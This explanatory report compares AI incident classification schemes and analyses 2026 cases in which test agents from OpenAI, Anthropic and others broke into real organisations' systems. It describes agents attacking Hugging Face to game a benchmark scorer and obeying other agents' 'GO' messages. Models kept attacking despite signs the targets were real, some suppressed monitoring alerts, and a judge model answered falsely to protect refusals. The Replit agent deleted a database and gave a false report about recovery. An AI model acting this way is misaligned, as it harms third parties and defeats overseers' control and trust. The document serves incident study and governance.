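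Lynch and colleagues found some evidence of this problem. They asked models to judge whether a Claude model had followed its operator's instructions, using transcripts in which it had refused on ethical grounds. The correct answer was always no. When Claude Mythos Preview was told that a "no" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, it answered wrongly in 85.6 percent of cases. When the stated consequence was reversed, it did so in 16.7 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given the original warning, was wrong in 11.1 percent of cases.

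Lynch and colleagues worry that an agent could sabotage work it objects to and that a judge with the same objection could fail to report it, so no person would find out. A judge model from another developer might help. But the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5.5 may be smaller on other subjects. Models from different developers may also share blind spots that this test didn't cover.

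## What AI incident databases count, 2018 to 2026

The last example used invented numbers for how many attacks and uninstructed failures the company's agents had each month. A real company has to estimate these numbers, and public collections of AI incidents are an obvious place to start. These collections have different entry rules, which are the conditions a case must meet to be included. If the rule requires an attacker, the collection will contain only attacks, however often AI systems do damage on their own.

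### Three entry rules

Every case study in MITRE's ATLAS needs an adversary, but the adversary can be a researcher demonstrating an attack, and the attack doesn't have to harm anyone.

The AI Incident Database has a much broader rule. The database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet without a settled name for its contents. McGregor (2026) went through the names he and his colleagues had rejected in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a NIST workshop. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" would have left out intentional harm. "Vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" don't describe events. "Misuse", "recalls" and "crashes" were too specific. They chose "incidents" because it covered both a criminal's deepfake and a self-driving car's collision. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it.

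The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm, for example to people's health, rights or property. This definition doesn't require an attacker either, so an agent that deletes a database unprompted could count as an incident, though it would never be an ATLAS case. ATLAS could include a researcher tricking a chatbot in a laboratory, which the OECD wouldn't count if it caused no harm.

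Sean McGregor, who directs the nonprofit behind the AI Incident Database, sorts its contents into three groups: security incidents, where the AI system is the target; misuse, where people intend harm; and accidents, where nobody does. The line between the first two depends partly on what a company forbids. If a user gets a company's hosted model to fulfill a request it isn't supposed to, McGregor counts that as a security incident. Adding a filter could therefore move some cases from misuse to security incidents, even if users' requests don't change.

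### Named risks and recorded events

Researchers at MIT maintain the AI Risk Repository, which lists risks that people have written about rather than incidents. The first version, from 2024, sorted 777 risks from 43 published frameworks by whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

| Question | Most common answer | Next answer |
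|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | AI system, 51 percent | Human, 34 percent |
| Is it intentional? | No, 37 percent | Yes, 35 percent |
| When does it arise? | After deployment, 65 percent | Before deployment, 10 percent |

(The remaining risks were ambiguous or unspecified.)

These percentages describe what authors chose to write about. If ten reports cover rogue AI and one covers faulty scheduling software, the repository will contain more entries on rogue AI, even if only the scheduling software has hurt anyone. The percentages do show that writers on AI risk, as a group, hadn't overlooked the AI system as a cause. If security practitioners overlook it, they do so despite a large literature about it.

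The MIT group's second classification sorts 24 risks by subject into seven domains. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* describes two uses of it. The group applied it to events from the AI Incident Database and found that the number of incidents was growing rapidly. More than 270 experts also predicted which of the 24 risks would do the most severe harm in the next five years. Their top three were dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition that leads companies to neglect safety, and cyberattacks and weapons development, which count as a single risk. The experts may well be right, but their ratings are forecasts and don't measure past harm.

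The most useful count of events comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and identified six ways AI had led to harm.

| Mechanism | Who intends harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer, and usually the user | Apps that make fake sexual images of real people |
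| Misuse | The user | Forum users imitated celebrities' voices to spread hateful messages |
| Attack on an AI system | The attacker | Users evaded ChatGPT's safeguards to get instructions for crimes |
| AI failure | Nobody | Faulty software in Arkansas miscalculated home care for more than 19 percent of a program's beneficiaries |
| Failure of human oversight | Nobody | Software flagged 97 percent of recorded English tests as suspicious, reviewers went along with it, and Britain canceled thousands of visas |
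| Integration harm | Nobody | Starbucks scheduling software worked as intended but left employees with unpredictable hours |

Hoffmann then checked the six mechanisms against a new, random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure was by far the most common, contributing to 89 incidents (44.5 percent). Given the sample size, the share in the whole database was probably between 38 and 51 percent. Another 48 incidents were either misuse or harm by design, but she couldn't tell which, because outsiders seldom know what model was involved or what its developer meant it for. The mechanism counts add up to more than 200 because several mechanisms can contribute to one incident.

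Hoffmann's count is strong evidence against at least the strict version of tool neutrality's causal claim. An AI system's own error helped cause the harm in a large share of recorded incidents, and Hoffmann concludes that most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms.

It is much less informative about model-originated failure, because "AI failure" is a broader category that includes biased sentencing software, car crashes caused by driver assistance and at least eleven wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition. A facial recognition program that returns the wrong face does its task badly, whereas the retailer's agent did something outside its task. Hoffmann's categories don't separate these two kinds of failure, so nobody can use the 89 to estimate how often agents take harmful shortcuts.

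The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm. The database had more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, but one incident can be a single event or a long series of events. ProPublica's investigation of the sentencing software COMPAS, for example, covered more than 18,000 people. McGregor's figure of 6,173 is a count of reports, and one incident can have many reports.

### Replit's deleted database under each scheme

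The Replit case from July 2025 is useful for comparing the schemes because its basic facts are fairly clear. Jason Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an application when it deleted his live database despite a code freeze. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

| Scheme | Classification of the deletion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's ATLAS | Not eligible | There was no adversary |
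| McGregor's three groups | Accident | Nobody intended the harm |
| OECD definition | Probably an incident | An AI system malfunctioned, though the loss was temporary |
| MIT's causal taxonomy | AI system, after deployment, intent disputable | The command was meant to delete, but nobody wanted the data gone |
| Hoffmann's six mechanisms | AI failure, perhaps with others | The agent broke an instruction, and no person checked the command first |
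| Raunak and Cihon's two categories | Misuse or malfunction | The AI was the source of the harm and not the target |

The schemes disagree most about intent. Under Hoffmann's scheme, the deletion is unintentional because no person wanted harm. MIT's taxonomy allows an AI system to be the cause of an intentional risk, and treats a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. One coder could reasonably mark the case intentional because a delete command is expected to delete data, while another could mark it unintentional because of the consequences for Lemkin. The retailer's shortcut is even harder to classify, since the agent cleared out the old records to get the update to install.

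Responsibility is also open to dispute. Replit had let an agent under development reach live data, and a coder using MIT's taxonomy could treat that decision as the real cause and mark the incident "human". Under Hoffmann's scheme, the same decision might count as integration harm. She allows several mechanisms for one incident, which suits this case better than having to choose one.

OWASP documents had already classified the Replit deletion as both a rogue agent incident and a supply chain attack. Someone counting attacks could therefore count it as one or zero, depending on which document they used. The later US term "control incident" would fit the deletion better than any of these labels, if Lemkin's account of the freeze is right.

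### OWASP's vote and its incident data

In August 2026 OWASP published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 incident records, so readers can compare practitioners' concerns with recorded incidents.

Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the security company ReversingLabs that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Software classifiers found 6,639 records with enough detail to sort, and the other 14 percent or so were dropped. The vote still counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want a single noisy year of data to override hundreds of practitioners. Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live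 in what an agent is* that Wilson also works for Exabeam, a security company.

The security company Invicti compares the two rankings in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). These four entries are the most informative:

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | How the vote and the data compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the data |
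| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | They agree |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | They agree |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom in the vote, near the top in the data |

Misinformation had the widest gap. OWASP uses the word for any false or misleading output that looks credible enough to influence a person, a program or another agent. It can happen without an attack. In an example from Invicti, an assistant reports a nonexistent critical flaw in a company's code, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. An agent with access to live systems might try to fix the nonexistent flaw.

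OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). This explanation is plausible, and if it is correct, the low count is not a reason to reduce those defenses.

But the counts can't confirm it. Roughly,

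recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone records

Suppose a database records 5 percent of successful injections. If attackers make 100,000 attempts and good defenses stop 99 percent of them, the database gains 50 incidents. If attackers make only 2,000 attempts and half succeed, it also gains 50. Injection is a large threat that defenders are mostly stopping in the first case, and a smaller threat that they are handling badly in the second. To tell the two apart, OWASP would need to know the number of attempts, or how often injection succeeds against systems with weak defenses.

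The choice of sources could also explain part of both gaps. An entry in a vulnerability database usually describes a product weakness that may never have hurt anyone, while a harm database contains events, often from news reports. Prompt injection affects nearly every language model, so a vendor may not file each case as a separate flaw. A chatbot's false answer, however, is easy to report as news. Misinformation might have ranked differently if OWASP had used a different mix of the two kinds of source.

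Averaging ranks might not produce OWASP's published order. If sensitive information disclosure came second in both the vote and the data, its weighted average would be 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2. Prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh in the data, would average at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 and lose first place. OWASP therefore probably either combined scores instead of ranks, with injection far ahead in the vote, or made some allowance for the defense effect. If it made an allowance, the data influenced the top entry less than the one-quarter weight suggests.

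The results give some support to the charge that practitioners neglect harm without an attacker. Practitioners ranked a risk that usually involves an attacker far above its place in the incident record, and ranked false answers, which need no attacker, far below their place. But they were ranking risks for security teams, and some may have thought false answers were a job for quality control.

Excessive agency is evidence on the other side, since practitioners voted it high and the data supported that ranking. The entry covers damaging actions whatever made the model go wrong. But we can't tell from the vote which causes practitioners had in mind, and much of the discussion of the list is about deception. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in a press release from OWASP (2026), recommends limiting "what a fooled agent can reach". In the same release, Wilson wrote more carefully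 that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled", which also covers cases like the retailer's agent, which nobody had fooled.

### The ATLAS cases compared with OWASP's list

*Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compared 52 ATLAS case studies with the OWASP list and found "substantial but uneven alignment". Some OWASP categories seldom appeared in the ATLAS cases, and some weaknesses were specific to one kind of input, such as images. OWASP's list also had no category for adversaries' preparations, which ATLAS records.

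That last gap makes sense, because OWASP ranks weaknesses in applications and an attacker's preparations happen elsewhere. The first gap is harder to interpret. A category could be scarce in ATLAS because attackers seldom exploit it, nobody has published a case, or the harm usually happens without an attacker and so doesn't qualify as a case. Misinformation would be scarce for the third reason even if it caused damage every day.

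### NIST's workshop on AI incidents

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told NIST to help bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams. NIST held a workshop on the subject on May 14, 2026, with more than 400 participants. McGregor and Thompson spoke there, and Raunak and Cihon proposed their two categories, "AI under attack" and "misuse or malfunction".

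Raunak and Cihon put reward hacking under malfunction, along with hallucinations and chatbots that encourage users' delusions, so NIST staff had included failures that originate in the model in their plans. But "malfunction" is a little misleading for reward hacking, because a model that games its scoring may be doing exactly what its training rewarded. Restoring it to its normal condition, as one would a broken pump, would then bring the problem back.

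Their working definition of an attack, taken from a government playbook, doesn't mention an adversary. It covers any occurrence that jeopardizes, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that the AI "enabled and/or created", or of information on them. Lemkin was building his application with Replit's agent, so the database arguably belonged to a system that the AI had created, and the deletion, against his orders, made its contents unavailable. A responder using only this definition could file the case under "AI under attack", but would file it under malfunction after also reading the category's description, "Adversarial compromise".

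NIST planned to update its existing cybersecurity incident guidance for attacks and to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction. The new recommendations would focus on harm to national security and public safety. A small company's lost database threatens neither, so the retailer's problem might fit the right category but receive low priority.

At the same workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, described three roles that AI can play in a cybersecurity incident. It can be the target, it can help an attacker write phishing messages or a defender set up a decoy to deceive people, or it can multiply someone's efforts, for example by running an attacker's campaign or detecting intruders. In the second and third roles, AI serves either an attacker or a defender, which is consistent with tool neutrality. None of the roles covers an agent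 that causes an incident while serving neither. However, Nelson's subject was the guidance on cybersecurity incidents, and his colleagues were handling malfunctions separately.

NIST published its workshop report, IR 8621, in November. According to the announcement, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". "Unintended actions" suits the retailer's agent better than "malfunction", because it doesn't imply that anything broke. NIST's planned work includes sharing information about incidents, collecting evidence and working out who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users.

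### Product liability and missing reports

At the workshop, McGregor gave another possible reason, besides tool neutrality, why companies publish little about their AI systems' accidents. Companies need records of accidents to improve their products, but the same records could help customers who sue over those products. He thinks this makes accident records "politically challenging" to collect. Security is "commercially simpler" because companies already work together on it. A company can also present itself as a victim after an attack, which is much harder after its own agent has deleted a customer's data.

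McGregor stated this as an observation, without figures. It fits with Qi and colleagues' legal point that a company may escape liability if an attacker's actions come between it and the harm. But some companies publish their failures. Anthropic described its own models' misbehavior in system cards, although laboratory test results are less useful to a plaintiff than evidence that a customer was injured. The Replit deletion became public because Lemkin, a customer, wrote about it.

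The two explanations have different implications for companies' private files. If liability is the main reason, the files should contain many accidents that never reach a public database. If tool neutrality is the main reason, the private files, like the public databases, should list few accidents, because staff would have recorded them as user errors or not at all. Outsiders can't inspect the files, but a change in the reporting rules would give them a clue. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes two such changes, partly modeled on aviation: a mandatory government database with reports that officials can investigate, and an anonymous channel for engineers to report failures. If accident reports increased sharply once engineers could file them without risk, McGregor's explanation would look much stronger.

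McGregor also suggests that governments collect accident data themselves, since they use AI widely and want it to work. A government agency that buys an AI agent has less to fear from a product liability case than the company that sold it.

So far, some new legal reporting duties apply mainly to attacks. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Constantin reports penalties of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, and notes that the law covers products, not how customers deploy agents. The Act also requires reports of severe security incidents, which might include some failures without an attacker, but it would not cover the retailer's decision to give its agent access to live data. If companies comply,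 Europe will soon have much better data on exploited flaws, and the gap between the two kinds of record could widen.

### Other biases in the counts

The AI Incident Database depends on journalists, and Hoffmann warns that it contains too many cases that attract attention or fit a current debate. She expects it to overcount misuse, particularly of generative AI, and to undercount less visible problems such as integration harm. Thompson notes that most harm from AI goes unreported. An agent's mistake inside a company is especially unlikely to make the news, since the people who know about it have little reason to publicize it.

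Even when someone reports an incident, the cause may be unclear. Turri gives three reasons: an AI system's behavior depends heavily on where it is deployed, things can go wrong at many points in its life, and it is hard to tell from a model's visible behavior why it did something. When a case could have been either deliberate harm or negligence, Hoffmann assumed there was no intent unless she had evidence of it. That is fair to the companies involved, but it moves some doubtful cases into the unintentional half of her scheme. This default mainly affects integration harm and has little effect on the 89 AI failures.

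Incident counts can rise because people use AI more, even if AI isn't becoming more dangerous. The database gained 279 incidents in roughly the first nine months of 2025, a period when AI use also grew. McGregor wants to measure harm relative to use, just as road safety experts measure it per mile traveled. If self-driving cars cover three times as many miles and crash half as often per mile, total crashes rise by 50 percent. For agents, the equivalent of a mile might be a completed task, but the companies that sell agents rarely publish how many tasks those agents complete.

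## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the official response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to attack it. Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators all published accounts, so the case is a good test of whether existing methods can describe harm that an agent starts.

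### The break-in at Hugging Face

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion driven "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but refers throughout to an "attacker". The company guessed that this attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely downloadable model that had none. Both guesses were sensible and assumed that somebody had sent the agents. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

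Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most they could do. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed "there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

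An ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to obtain a secret piece of data called a flag. METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI also intended the agents to work alone.

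Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that the specified flaw can't be used to break into 30 to 40 percent of the programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks improvised a message board, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed on it were among those 198.

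METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. The agents were among tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

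METR looked for the agents' motive in their messages and chains of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts. OpenAI had first described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test, and said they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they got each flag. They broke into Hugging Face partly to look for clues about how to fool that check.

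OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists less common reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks or obtaining credentials for the group.

None of these reasons involves wanting to hurt Hugging Face, just as the retailer's agent wasn't trying to hurt the retailer. But the retailer's agent may never have considered whether it was allowed to delete the database. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and cited its goal as a reason to continue. Others refused to take part, and one called it "clearly unethical."

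Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. This is a striking example of how copies of one model can make the same bad choice, although these copies were also persuading one another.

Many of the agents acted on instructions from other agents, which makes it harder to say who instructed whom. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the assigned program. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization. METR notes that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which could explain why they followed such messages.

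METR's figures are approximate. There was too much text for people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had misled it. OpenAI also chose which dates METR could examine, and it could redact non-public information, although METR wrote that any important redactions were marked.

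### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records of hacking tests, and by September it had found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Each prompt described the test to Claude as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access available.

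| Model | What it did | What it did when its targets appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Reasoned its way back to the conclusion that everything was simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognized that the company was real, but kept attacking |
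| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30 before the fourth case came to light, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model. The models had been told that nothing they encountered was real, and Anthropic thought they had "arguably reasonably" believed it.

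In September Anthropic changed its mind and called the behavior misaligned. It had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs the model had received during the attack, one at a time and without the earlier context. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. Researchers also edited the record of the attack to make it clearer that the internet was real, then reran the model from points partway through. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

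Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which Anthropic calls "biased reasoning". It called the willingness to risk harm for the sake of a task "recklessness". Anthropic also said it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. The same caution applies to METR's finding about motive, which also relies on what the agents wrote. The agents' behavior gives that finding some support, though, because much of the work they assigned one another was about fooling the scorer.

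Anthropic's cases were smaller than OpenAI's. Each run involved a single copy of Claude, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the model had done.

Meta and Google confirmed similar cases in which their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

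### Who or what was at fault

In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Recorded Future, which sells information about security threats, blames the people who ran the test. The company accepts that the agents chose and combined the steps of the attack themselves, but it is more worried that the operators didn't watch for unauthorized activity or prepare to stop it. If the test required removing a model's safeguards, it argues, OpenAI should have relied more on other controls, such as strict network isolation and automatic shutdown. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar similarly considers the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

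OpenAI's own account strongly supports this view. One of its teams noticed the agents' messages and unapproved internet access in late May. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, staff cleared an earlier message board without understanding what it was and restarted the tests. OpenAI already had software that monitored chains of thought, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

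Recorded Future doesn't defend tool neutrality, however. It warns that an agent "does not need malicious intent to cause harm", and that one told to fix a vulnerability might decide to change production code, which is very close to the retailer's case. It also says that an organization stays accountable for what its agents choose to do. A security practitioner can therefore treat the agent as the source of a threat and still hold people responsible.

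Anthropic places more of the responsibility on the model. It agrees that isolating the tests would have prevented its four incidents, but it also wrote that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail." This conclusion was inconvenient for a company that sells Claude, and it replaced an earlier one that put more of the blame on the test setup.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" but doesn't allege that anyone at OpenAI ordered it.

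Bonta's argument depends on how the models behave. He describes them as unpredictable and often willing to take destructive and deceptive actions to finish a task. If they only did what users intended, it would be much harder to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen an attack that nobody wanted. He rejects the word "rogue" because it suggests that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. He is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation of the first law, along with court orders and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. If a court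 counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but the orders to change OpenAI's testing probably matter more than the penalties.

An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google support his point that the problem is common, but they don't refute the allegation that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards. The two sides also disagree about who noticed first. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's August report,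 its own alert on July 19 started the investigation, which connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

Two experiments suggest that the models and their surroundings both mattered. Anthropic put several models through the same simulated version of a test with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, so the difference came from the models. OpenAI instead changed the surroundings. Adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers could reduce its measure of the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The results don't establish which factor matters more, because the tests were different and the Anthropic models may have behaved differently in a simulation than they would on the real internet.

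OpenAI also found a cause in training. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents probed more often for hidden files, evaluation code and network settings, and the training then reinforced this behavior. This is a fault in the model, but people designed the training that produced it.

The Hugging Face case is therefore strong evidence against the strict causal claim that harm begins with a user's intent. The looser claim, that harm begins with intent or a mistake, fits the case better, since OpenAI clearly made mistakes. But the looser claim doesn't help an analyst much before the event. She could list "nobody is monitoring the test" as a mistake, but she would already have to suspect what the agents might do unmonitored to see why it was serious.

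### The Hugging Face case under four methods

One might expect methods that grew up around attackers to describe the agents' actions well and the source of the harm badly. STRIDE, Microsoft's six-letter checklist of threats, does exactly this. All six letters apply:

- Spoofing: the agents used other people's credentials.
- Tampering: some of them altered the record of their own commands, in small tests.
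- Repudiation: the same technique could have hidden what they had done.
- Information disclosure: they reached private datasets and internal credentials.
- Denial of service: earlier agents had caused the outage at OpenAI.
- Elevation of privilege: they gained administrator-level control in parts of Hugging Face's network.

STRIDE has no category for who or what does these things, so it doesn't prompt a team to consider an agent's own choices.

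ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, can probably also describe many of the agents' actions. Recorded Future observes that the techniques were mostly familiar from attacks by people, such as stealing credentials and moving from one machine to the next. MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, might suit them better, because the agents mostly attacked ordinary servers rather than a model. ATLAS also assumes that an adversary is behind the attack. The case therefore seemed to fit ATLAS on July 16, when Hugging Face thought an attacker had sent the agents. By July 21 the fit looked doubtful, although nothing in Hugging Face's logs had changed. MITRE could solve this by counting the agents themselves as the adversary.

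The four types of threat source in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* classify sources rather than actions. They fit these agents better than they fit the retailer's agent. An assessor at Hugging Face could reasonably call the agents adversarial, because they were capable, chose a target, and found new routes when one failed. Even the scale for intent applies, because its lowest level includes an adversary who "seeks to usurp" an organization's systems, and these agents tried to take over servers.

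An assessor at OpenAI would have more trouble classifying the agents. "Accidental" covers the staff who restarted the tests but not the agents, and "structural" covers software that fails, whereas these agents were very good at breaking into systems. "Adversarial" fits how they behaved, since they later took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but the goal of that behavior was to pass a test that OpenAI had set.

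Whether ASI10, the "Rogue Agents" entry in OWASP's list for agents, fits the break-ins depends on which of its published descriptions a reader uses. The description "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" identifies the source of the threat well and covers some of the actions, but it is too general for Hugging Face to work out which credentials to revoke. The entry doesn't fit if it is described as "malicious or compromised", unless persuasion by another agent counts as compromise.

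| Method | Actions | Source | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Described well | No category | Actions |
| ATLAS | Mostly described | Assumes an adversary | Actions |
| NIST's four source types | Outside their purpose | "Adversarial" fits for Hugging Face, and less well for OpenAI | Source, with some stretching |
| ASI10, broad description | General terms only | Named | Source |
| ASI10, narrow description | General terms only | Wrong | Neither |

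The expectation is therefore only half right. STRIDE and ATLAS describe only what the agents did, while NIST's types and the broad version of ASI10 describe only what started it. A team could cover both by using one from each pair, for example by asking what a rogue agent might do under each letter of STRIDE.

### The October guidance on control incidents

The guide to control incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 first identifies an incident by its source, the AI agent. The agent's "significant uninstructed actions" count only if they compromise limits that the operator set to define the task or to keep people in charge of it. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but foreseeably could have. If an agent tried to delete the retailer's database but lacked permission, the attempt would probably be a near-miss.

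"Uninstructed" rules out anything that the operator or "any adversarial source" directed. A footnote excludes prompt injection and the actions of an "intentionally backdoored model", one with a hidden trigger built in. In both cases a person chose the harm and used the agent to cause it. The agencies don't treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident. That wording seems to leave room for mixed cases, in which an injected instruction starts the incident and the agent then goes further by itself.

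The Hugging Face break-in meets the definition, but the definition doesn't settle whether an agent was instructed when it obeyed another agent's "GO" message. The agent that wrote "GO" was not the second agent's operator, but if it counts as an adversarial source, the second agent's attack was instructed. Even then, the event as a whole qualifies because no person had instructed the first agent to attack Hugging Face.

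Anthropic's incidents are less clear, because Anthropic told Claude to find a flag and set no limits on where to look. Still, the agencies give "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error" as an example of what can happen in a control incident, and that describes these cases well. Anthropic would not have recognized an attack on a real security company as part of its request.

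Another gap in the definition is that it mentions operators and adversaries but not ordinary users. A customer might innocently ask a shop's agent for a refund that the shop's policy forbids, and the agent might pay it. On a literal reading, that payment would be uninstructed even though the customer asked for it, because neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The word "significant" would exclude most such cases, but not expensive ones.

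The agencies classify control incidents by their source, an AI system, and cybersecurity incidents by their target, a system or information, so one event can involve both. OpenAI's control incident caused Hugging Face's cybersecurity incident. Each organization can tell from its label what to fix. An agent can also cause a control incident without attacking a computer, for example by making an unauthorized payment or moving machinery.

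This solves much of the problem in the comparison above, because a team can use the control incident category for the source and an existing method for the actions. But someone still has to find out whether an outsider directed the agent. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI to study the agents' behavior, and it had access to their reasoning. The retailer would have neither, so it might not be able to tell whether a hidden instruction in a support ticket caused the deletion, and therefore which kind of incident it had.

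Several of the ten practices address what went wrong over the summer. Operators should keep agents to intended channels of communication, which OpenAI failed to do, and state the limits of a task clearly, which Anthropic hadn't done. They should also secure the monitors. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

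Another practice is to design security controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". NIST's 2012 scales did not cover a threat source with skill but no hostile aim. Operators who follow this practice plan for one without first having to determine the agent's goal.

The guide uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier US documents used "AI". NIST's slides for its May workshop were about AI incident management, but when NIST announced the workshop report in November, it called the subject SI incident management. The guide isn't limited to machines that outperform people at everything, and its definition of an agent would cover the retailer's. The retailer might never learn this, because a manager with a faulty AI agent is unlikely to search for advice on super intelligence.

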